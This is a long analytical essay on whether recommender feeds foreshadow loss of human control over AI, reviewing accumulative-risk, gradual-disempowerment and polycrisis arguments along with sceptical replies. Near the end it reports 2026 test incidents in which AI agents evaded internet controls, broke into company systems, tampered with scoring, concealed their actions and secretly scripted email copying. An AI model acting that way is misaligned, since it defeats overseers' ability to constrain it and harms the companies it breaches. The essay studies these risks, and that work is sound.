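Harris and Raskin's account is more vulnerable than Russell's to the objection that newspapers competed for attention too. Their best answer is that platforms are hard to regulate once people depend on them, which they call entanglement. Teenagers without an account are left out of their friends' social lives, and journalists and politicians need the platforms to reach an audience. Harris and Raskin want governments to act on generative AI before society depends on it in the same way. That advice would be sensible even if feeds had done much less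 damage than Harris believes. He offers little evidence in these talks that feeds, rather than other causes, broke democracies or made a generation anxious.

### Feeds as a practice ground

On the EA Forum, Vendrov and Nixon use the comparison to propose that people worried about advanced AI should work on aligning recommender systems with their users' values. One reason they give is that the techniques might carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

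They want recommenders to serve what users would choose if they had more information and time to think. A user might tell such a system that she wants to get fit, and then see slightly more videos that help. Or the system might show her each month how she divided her time between politics, sport and entertainment, ask how she would like to divide it, and adjust its recommendations.

Recommenders share several problems with more capable AI systems. Both have to learn what people value from limited and unreliable feedback, explain their choices, and ask people what they want. Researchers can test solutions on a recommender's millions of users, whereas much safety research used small artificial environments. Recommenders also face real adversaries, including intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to push their own websites up the rankings. A method that works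 on a large platform despite these attacks has passed a harder test than most laboratories could set.

Vendrov and Nixon also estimate the benefits. They calculate that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on services that use recommenders, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would be equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. They also estimate that solving the problem for recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the alignment problem for AGI. Vendrov admits to "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the last estimate is little more than a guess about how much the two problems overlap.

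They acknowledge that the plan could backfire. Software that can detect and filter out anger can also be used to provoke it. More seriously, people who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand over more decisions to AI, and the methods that worked on recommenders might fail on more capable systems. Success with feeds would then contribute to a passive loss of control.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that their evidence of harm from recommenders was poor, and that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could know whether a change would help or hurt. In October 2021 they added a note accepting that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that their main argument did not depend on it. They were right, because feeds could be a useful practice ground even if they harmed nobody, as long as the solutions carried over. Their argument is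 an unusually modest version of the shared-mechanism claim.

Shah's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that someone who wants to align AGI should work on whatever helps most with that, which is unlikely to be recommenders. Events have partly supported his view, since chatbots now give researchers millions of users and a great deal of feedback in ordinary language, without their having to work on feeds first. In his 2023 testimony, Russell describes how people ranked ChatGPT's answers so that the system could learn which were better, which is close to the kind of learning that Vendrov and Nixon hoped to develop on recommenders.

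Some researchers have still used recommenders as a test case. Carroll and colleagues built a model that estimates how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and found in simulations that a recommender could avoid manipulative behaviour and still attract engagement. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing all changes to users' preferences, since people sometimes welcome them, as when someone wants to acquire a taste for opera. It proposes that systems learn users' preferences about their own preferences, which would matter as much for a chatbot as for a feed.

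The platforms have been slower to follow. Vendrov and Nixon thought companies would adopt aligned recommenders once somebody showed they were practical and profitable, but put the chance that their model of the problem was badly wrong at about 30%. In May 2026, X was still ranking posts in its main feed by predicted engagement.

### Whether a feed is aligned with its owner

When a feed increases viewing time and leaves some users lonelier, a sceptic can say that nothing went wrong with the AI. The company wanted users' attention and the software got it, so the software was aligned with its owner.

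An owner who is content with a machine has not lost control of it, so it doesn't help much to reply that misalignment can also mean failing the users. Russell's chapter mentions the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares uncontrollable AI to fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at humanity's expense. But on that comparison, the misaligned party is the company that runs the feed, and the feed is only its tool.

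A better reply is that the owners did not intend, foresee or want many of the effects. In the 2023 talk, Harris says that engineers at YouTube did not know that better recommendations would lead people into "rabbit holes". *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how an online shop's software might learn to shift customers' preferences to sell more, without anyone intending it to. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan told Prospect that a machine instructed to sell more fertility treatment might learn to encourage people to delay having children, and that the people who built it "wouldn't even know".

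This reply works well for effects that damaged the owner's business or that nobody had noticed. YouTube's misleading thumbnails were a case of misalignment with the owner by any definition, but the company changed the objective, which shows that it was still in control.

The reply is weaker once the owner knows about the problem. In 2013 Harris wrote a slide deck warning Google that technology companies were damaging people's attention, and he told Bartlett that within a day or so hundreds of colleagues were viewing it at once. After that, Google could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. In 2024 Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter, warned that social media algorithms were eroding people's free will (Hetzner, 2024, *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media algorithms are draining people*). Musk, who by then owned the company, replied that Dorsey was right. A one-line post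 is weak evidence of what Musk wanted, but he had the power to change the feed, and two years later it still ranked posts by engagement.

An owner might regret an effect but keep it because rivals would gain from any restraint. Similarly, Russell says in the 2026 interview that the heads of AI companies are frightened of what they are building but can't leave the race. This supports Harris and Raskin's account, in which people control each machine but not the competition. It gives less support to the idea that the software itself did something nobody intended.

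The objection therefore counts most against the weak claim, because owners have known for years that engagement is a poor measure of what is good for users, and many have kept using it. It counts less against the strong claim, because if software learned to change people too gradually for anyone to notice, its owner could not have knowingly chosen that result, even while profiting from it.

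## The view that damage to public judgement builds up into loss of control

A social media feed may do what its owner wants and still leave a country worse at telling truth from falsehood and at settling disagreements. Several writers on AI risk worry about this damage whether or not the software is misaligned. They think it could combine with other harms from AI, none of them catastrophic alone, until a society collapses or its people lose control over the future.

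### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a superintelligent system does overwhelming damage in one abrupt event. Her main example is the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine acquires computing power, factories and energy because these help it make more paperclips, and it gets rid of people who might switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts the process.

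The accumulative kind follows the same course as Chin's gradual loss of control, from many small disruptions to a final trigger, and ends in a collapse that society cannot reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where a single emission does very little but the total may do permanent harm. The disruptions come from many AI systems, each affecting only part of society, such as the labour market or the news. A social media feed could therefore contribute to an accumulative catastrophe without any of the abilities an AI would need to take over the world.

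Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can absorb a shock of up to 10. Five separate harms each reduce that capacity by 1, leaving it at 5, and then a shock of 6 hits. No single harm would have been enough to make the society fail, since its capacity would still have been 9. But preventing any one of the five would have left a capacity of 6, which is just enough to absorb the shock.

It is hard to say how much any one harm matters in such a case. If there had been six harms instead of five, preventing one of them would not have changed the outcome. Simple addition also ignores that harms can amplify each other, which Kasirzadeh thinks is important. If the first harm removed 1, the second 2 and the third 3, just three harms would reduce the capacity from 10 to 4.

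### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and agents run much of daily life and mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Manipulation is the harm most closely related to social media. On this view, fake videos and personalised propaganda have damaged public debate so badly that rational discussion is nearly impossible. AI assistants built into recommender systems keep trying to influence each person and adapt to the response, and each success makes that person easier to influence again.

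Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell forgeries from real documents or messages from friends. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. AI systems violate people's privacy routinely and single some people out for unfair scrutiny.

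The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have damaged public judgement and left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

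In this scenario, manipulation reduces the society's ability to deal with the blackouts but doesn't cause them. It is like the harms that lowered the capacity from 10 to 5. But the scenario doesn't show how much difference this makes, because Kasirzadeh chose such a large shock. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents might be a shock of 12, which would overwhelm even a society with its full capacity of 10. The scenario would show more if it used a crisis that a healthy society would clearly survive.

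### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that could happen without a triggering event. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, largely because they depend on human work and thought. Voters and customers also steer these systems deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may be the stronger influence, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

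In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and most have it because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work better or more cheaply, wages would shrink, and people's wants would have less influence on what the economy produces. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would become less competitive than rivals that didn't.

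States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues mention "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, as examples of governments that can be less responsive because they depend less on their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would likewise have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated weapons would not face.

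Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This limits how much damage an ideology can do, because one that ruins its followers tends to disappear when they lose out to other groups. If AI systems wrote, spread and even consumed most of a culture, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing a problem in one of these three systems can weaken another, so the systems may not keep each other in check. If a government used AI profits to pay everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would then depend on the state while the state depended less on them. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

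In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities such as land and energy, and might eventually die out.

Recommender systems are a small part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues note that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and expect more capable AI to find and exploit people's weaknesses faster. Faster cultural change might then produce more polarising political stories and more compelling conspiracy theories. They also suggest that human artists might one day work mainly for AI audiences, much as people already tailor their posts to the quirks of a feed.

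Feeds are a poor example of the central mechanism, however, because platforms still need people. A platform could replace human authors with AI-generated posts, but advertisers would still want human viewers. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Feeds are a better example of this claim, which is close to Russell's argument about clicks and doesn't require people to become unnecessary.

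### From polarisation to weaker government

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present-day AI is already an existential risk factor, and they give polarisation a much larger role. In their account, recommender systems may polarise the public, and a polarised public elects representatives who are less willing to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws on pressing problems, including existential risks. Social media may also leave people less informed and so more open to disinformation, which erodes trust in democratic institutions.

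They set out these connections in a diagram. Social media affects political decision-making, which affects the risk from every source, but it also has more direct links to pandemics and environmental disaster. During a pandemic, for example, governments need people to trust them enough to wear masks and accept vaccines, and false claims about COVID-19 spread widely on social media. The diagram has no direct link from social media to unaligned artificial general intelligence, where the danger comes from an arms race in which states or companies neglect safety to get ahead. Social media could still make that danger worse by weakening government in general.

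Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that the diagram gives a rough idea of which effects of AI matter most. They tentatively choose tension between states, which bears on five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they call any such ranking speculative. Because theirs is a position paper, they argue that the links are plausible without estimating their strength. They also mostly leave out ways AI could help people deal with existential risks.

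### Several crises at once

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, divides the accumulative argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm; these harms will interact, making them much worse together than the sum of each alone; and the result will be bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales doesn't claim this is likely. He compares his approach to the way NASA considers how a space mission could fail, which aims to find failures plausible enough to investigate.

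The harms Bales considers include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He discusses feeds mainly as a means of delivering disinformation, since recommender systems can determine who receives which piece. Polarisation is one of several effects disinformation might have, and Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little influence on election results so far.

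The second claim rests mainly on the idea that some harms make a society worse at dealing with others. Inequality can lead to conflict when ambitious people see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it. A series of emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can avoid many of the harms, for instance by using private hospitals, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

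Bales sees three ways this could end in catastrophe. First, a few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. Second, AI could take over a society that had been actively weakened. This would require less capable AI than taking over a healthy society, particularly if people had already handed AI much of the power. Third, a whole society could passively lose control through what Bales calls "systemic control loss". Groups that delegate decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, until AI systems made most of the decisions that shape society. Some of these systems would optimise for measurable targets such as GDP instead of human wellbeing, as social media feeds optimise for engagement.

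He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, and sets aside possibilities such as AI improving cyber defence more than cyberattacks. He also accepts that harms can offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might prevent other harms by leading governments to regulate AI carefully. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when the aim is to describe a danger, but it gives readers little basis for judging how probable the danger is.

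### Collapse or a lasting loss of influence

These writers all describe damage that builds up gradually, but they disagree about where polarisation fits in and how the process ends.

| | Place of polarisation | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | One result of manipulation, which makes recovery harder | Collapse that cannot be reversed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | A possible by-product of faster cultural change | Lasting loss of human influence, perhaps extinction |
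| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | A cause of weaker government | Higher risk of several catastrophes |
| Bales | One possible effect of disinformation | Extreme concentration of power, systemic control loss or AI takeover |

If political hostility disappeared but AI continued to advance, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument about feeds and legislatures would lose its middle step. The society Kasirzadeh describes would recover somewhat better from a blackout, and the one Bales describes would still face unemployment, cyberattacks and inequality. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hardly change, because citizens who got on well could still lose their influence if nobody needed their work. Polarisation is therefore a cause in the first account, one contributor among many in the next two, and almost incidental in the last.

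The end states differ just as much. Everyone would notice a collapse like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas relative disempowerment could look like success, with fast growth, low crime and efficient public services. Kasirzadeh's ending is also not obviously a loss of control over AI. AI systems help to cause the disaster, but they need electricity, and few may still be running if civilisation can't keep its power on. Bales and Kulveit et al. describe something closer to the usual meaning of loss of control, in which the systems keep running and people can no longer direct them.

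### Whether societies would recover

Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly become global. She gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, and international connections also helped to distribute vaccines. Interconnection makes it easier for a crisis to spread, but that alone does not make the damage permanent.

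Grey and Segerie's classification of risks in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports the objection. They list the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI-powered disinformation as a catastrophic risk, meaning a disaster that generally allows eventual recovery. They add that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation is possible but, according to earlier research, extremely improbable. However, their existential risks include permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Their classification therefore counts against Kasirzadeh's ending more than against Kulveit and colleagues'.

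Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer to the objection. They accept that societies have committed terrible abuses and changed course, but point out that even the worst regimes relied on people. This left people with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down. If AI removed that reliance, past recoveries would be a poor guide to the future. The answer works only if AI displaces most human work and thought, and the history of social media provides very little evidence about whether it will.

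Recovery also depends on timing. Suppose the society in the invented example needs ten years to repair each harm. If a harm occurs every twenty years, its capacity never falls below 9. If five harms occur within eight years, its capacity falls to 5 before the first repair is complete. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries within a general decline, so her argument requires damage to build up faster than society repairs it. Bales gives a reason to expect this, since repeated disasters can wear people out and leave institutions less able to repair the damage. Neither estimates how often the harms would occur or how long repair would take.

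### Whether accumulation can be tested

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because a weakened society may look the same as a resilient one until a shock hits that only the resilient one could absorb. Supporters of the hypothesis could therefore treat a crisis as evidence that damage had built up, but explain a decade without a crisis by saying that damage was still building up.

Kasirzadeh discusses the related objection that the many small effects of AI are too complex to track or predict. She replies that this complexity is an advantage, because it makes her model more realistic than the paperclip story and shows what regulators should monitor. She recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to simulate how harms interact.

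This is a sensible research programme, but the model may be untestable even if it is realistic. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to recognise when a disruption has become critical and how to calculate the combined effect of several harms. She concludes only that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, and her case for either route rests largely on imagined scenarios.

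Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still produce. They say that researchers still need to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger. Their theory can still be tested, because it predicts that governments would become less responsive to their citizens if AI did most mental work and governments got most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies.

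Oil revenue offers an imperfect test of this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens' work and collects high taxes from them, so it is much less independent of them than the future state that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, take a more detailed approach in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026. They think research on gradual disempowerment describes the broad course of events, and they want to identify the specific ways institutions fail. They present this as a complement to that research, but it also addresses one of the research's weaknesses, because specific failures are easier to look for.

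One of their examples is a public consultation in which citizens use AI to write their submissions. Officials have often taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author knew and cared about the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it is no longer good evidence of either, even if every submission comes from a real person and breaks no rules. A large number of submissions could also overwhelm the staff who read them. Another example is a chatbot that agrees with each user in private and so strengthens the beliefs they already hold.

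Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures they describe are already visible to some degree, and that none requires AI to replace human work completely. They propose using simulations to test how institutions would cope. Agencies can also count the submissions they receive and record how long they take to answer them, so researchers could find out within a few years whether this kind of damage is building up.

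## The view that feeds are not a precursor

Most of the arguments so far depend on feeds doing serious damage, or on their resembling the kind of AI that people could lose control of. Some critics reply that feeds are ordinary software, and that people can manage AI as they have managed other technologies. Others think feeds do much less damage than people claim in public debate. A third group fears losing control of AI, but thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are much better evidence of the danger than a program for ranking posts.

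### Feeds as ordinary software

Software that only looks for patterns in people's past reactions can still seem cunning. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan gives the example of advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus, which may make people who keep seeing them suspect that somebody enjoys disgusting them. But people click on advertisements so rarely that a revolting picture counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on it, and the software does not count the viewers who leave the page at once.

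A feed's effects also depend on the platform's design and on how users spread posts. In one of Narayanan's simulations, a platform made people 10% less likely to see a post that appeared in their feeds, and the post still reached almost as many people. When the reduction was 20%, its reach fell to about a tenth. Such sudden drops can happen because sharing has a threshold. If every 100 people who see a post pass it on to 120 more, its audience keeps growing. A 10% cut reduces the 120 to 108, so the post still spreads, but a 20% cut reduces it to 96, and the post gradually dies out.

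This offers a simpler explanation for some of what Russell attributes to software that learns to change people. An angry post may spread because many people chose to share it, even if no model has learned that anger makes users predictable. The software is also fairly bad at predicting what will spread. Narayanan cites a 2016 attempt to predict retweet counts, in which the best model explained no more than half of the variation and was barely better than one that didn't use the message's content. Newer models may do better, but this is some reason to doubt that feeds steer people's politics over months or years.

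Narayanan's account is less reassuring about control, because he thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their software. When Facebook introduced its weighted score in 2018, it counted a reshare as 30 likes. The company realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Narayanan thinks this change may also have backfired, because Facebook kept a high weight for comments, which divisive posts attract.

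Facebook's engineers could change the weights, but they could not reliably predict the results. Road planners have a similar problem, since a new road can slow traffic across a whole network. On this view, people have limited control over feeds for a reason that applies to many complicated systems and has little to do with AI.

### Why institutions might keep control of AI

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view to AI in general in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. They also count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. Electricity made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory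 owners redesigned their factories around production lines. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two steps in losing control of AI. Greater capability might give AI systems more power, and that power might then lead to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they focus on making powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. A company can restrict which files and accounts a system may use, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. The flash crash of 2010 led to similar circuit breakers in share trading.

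They also expect organisations to try AI on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it a factory to run. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful. Among firms developing self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety outcomes, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

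Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their own example of how this can go wrong. TikTok's success put pressure on its rivals to fill their feeds with more recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons why social media turned out differently from transport. First, when a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is extremely hard to show that a feed made a country angrier. Second, societies have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

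Feeds are still a precursor in one sense, because the makers of feeds and of more advanced AI systems both have little reason to prevent harms that nobody can trace to their products. This shared mechanism consists of weak incentives and slow regulation, and it does not require a machine to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI may erode social trust and weaken democracy and the press. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they think such accumulating harms are unlikely to be existential, and they blame people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests.

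The weakest part of their case is the assumption that institutions able to keep control of AI will do so. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommends strengthening the defences of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets instead of restricting which AI models companies can release. They admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this would require. When they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as auditing and transparency.

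AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes whether outside controls would be enough without alignment, and objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements ruled out an impact. The example is a good argument for research, which they support, but if the measurements had taken twenty years, people would have had to decide how much to prepare before they knew the result.

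### How much false and extreme content people see

Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a figure that news reports repeated widely. But those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*. They argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see, overstates the role of algorithms in showing it to them, and treats correlations as proof that social media causes wider social problems.

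Averages can also mislead, because a small minority sees most of this material.

| Content | Group that saw most of it | Its share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter links to dubious websites, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% of users | 70% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |

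Suppose 1,000 people see 10,000 dubious links in total, an average of ten each. If 1% of the people account for 80% of that total, ten people see 800 links each and the other 990 see about two each, so nobody sees close to the average number.

Budak and colleagues think these heavy consumers mostly look for the material themselves. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many of the channels' viewers were subscribers or followed links from other websites. When researchers gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and had them follow YouTube's recommendations, the recommendations led to less partisan material than the people had watched. After the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users turned to similar sites, and their overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. David Rothschild, an economist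 at Microsoft Research and one of the review's authors, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for someone to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the communication researcher Sacha Altay add that people are hard to persuade. They argue that people judge a claim by what they already believe and how much they trust its source, so false stories appeal mostly to people already inclined to believe them. Consistent with this, research reviewed by Budak and colleagues found that seeing the Russian accounts' tweets was not associated with any change in voters' attitudes or behaviour, and that the effects of media on people's beliefs tend to fade quickly.

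If all this is right, it badly weakens the argument that feeds might contribute to loss of control by spreading disinformation that misleads the public, which then governs badly. It weakens the argument about polarisation much less. A feed could make people hate their opponents without any misinformation, by showing them true stories about the opponents' worst behaviour. Budak and colleagues explicitly leave divisive content and mental health out of their review. The extremism researcher Berger (2024) similarly complains that the review refutes only three very specific claims.

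Rarity also does not guarantee that harm is small. On a platform with 200 million users, 1% is two million people, far more than it takes to start a riot. Budak and colleagues mention worrying research that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and they want platforms to measure what their most extreme users see. They also accept that platforms might push news organisations towards sensational coverage, which would affect people who never open a feed.

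Other researchers remain unconvinced. In 2024, Scientific American reported a "vigorous debate" among academics and quoted another commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Much of the evidence on exposure is also several years old and comes from the United States and western Europe. In 2020, Facebook devoted only 13% of the time it spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content to countries outside the United States, and Budak and colleagues expect people in poorer countries to see more of this content. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a 2024 article in a Harvard journal, reports that platforms are sharing less data with researchers, particularly in the Global South, so better evidence may be slow to arrive. The finding that most people see little extreme content is therefore fairly secure for the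 countries and years studied, but much less so for others.

### What agents can do that feeds cannot

A ranking model can only score posts. It can't open a bank account or try another approach if the first one fails. If engineers replace it, it does nothing to stop them. It therefore lacks the planning, general competence and ability to resist correction that active loss of control would require.

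AI agents came much closer to loss of control in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and had relaxed some of their safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

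The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as the testers had intended. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some interfered with the scoring or looked for ways to hide what they had done. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. In November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Anthropic has also reported incidents.

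| | Ranking model | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured target | Predicted reactions to posts | Score on a test |
| What it can do | Put posts in order | Exchange messages, exploit weaknesses, enter other systems |
| Effect of a barrier | Stops it | Agents found ways around it |
| Harm | Spread across many users and hard to trace | Break-ins at two known companies |

Both the agents and the feeds optimise a proxy. OpenAI used the test score to measure skill at the assigned tasks, and the agents pursued the score by means that nobody had authorised, much as a feed can raise clicks without benefiting its users. The agency objection therefore does not refute the claim that the two share a mechanism. It shows that a badly chosen target becomes far more dangerous when the system can act on the world in many ways. Russell is consistent in treating feeds as an example of the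 problem while saying, as he did in November 2026, that "significant loss of control events" are already happening.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and treats what they did as learned tactics, though still a reason for concern. But a United Nations scientific panel, as reported by Hindustan Times, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Software that follows learned tactics without a will of its own could meet that definition. People's ability to stop feeds is therefore a better reason to exclude them than their lack of intentions.

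Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks agents may not remain under our collective control. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he argues that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible, and have some way to force a shutdown. A known company runs Facebook's feed, and a government could order it to switch the feed off. But the harm may be harder to trace with a feed than with an agent that breaks into a named company.

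Joseph also suggests that the danger from agents may come from swarms of them, each fairly harmless, that do damage only collectively and over time. That sounds much more like social media. Passive loss of control, in which people give control away, also doesn't require the software to plan anything. Agents are clearly the nearer precursor to AI that resists control, but the agency objection gives no reason to think they are the nearer precursor to passive loss of control.

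### Attention and accountability

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now. The same worry applied to feeds is that people would treat harm to users mainly as a sign of a future disaster, while the companies responsible would not have to answer for it.

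Loi and colleagues mainly object to ranking policies by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose one policy would certainly protect a million people from manipulation, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. If the future might hold ten trillion people, the second policy counts as saving 100 million lives and far outweighs the first. Loi and colleagues argue that such probabilities are only personal judgements about unprecedented events. They also reject the idea that a large enough benefit elsewhere can make up for violating somebody's rights. And they think a focus on distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits.

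The objection to false precision is good, but the claim about lost attention needs more evidence. Loi and colleagues point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed 336 million dollars to AI safety research, but that doesn't show the money would otherwise have gone towards holding platforms to account. Calling feeds a precursor might even help, by giving people who worry mainly about the distant future a reason to care about present harms.

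Loi and colleagues come close to offering such a reason themselves. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and societies then cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI, and they complain that people who study long-term risk neglect it. This is a causal-contributor argument, much like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's.

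Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) lend some support to the charge of speculation. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to pay more attention to how AI is embedded in society today, since any future AI would have to develop from there. Feeds would be an obvious subject for such research. They searched for papers in September 2024, so the review does not cover the agent incidents of 2026, which have made at least some of the concern less speculative.

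### Where the denials conflict

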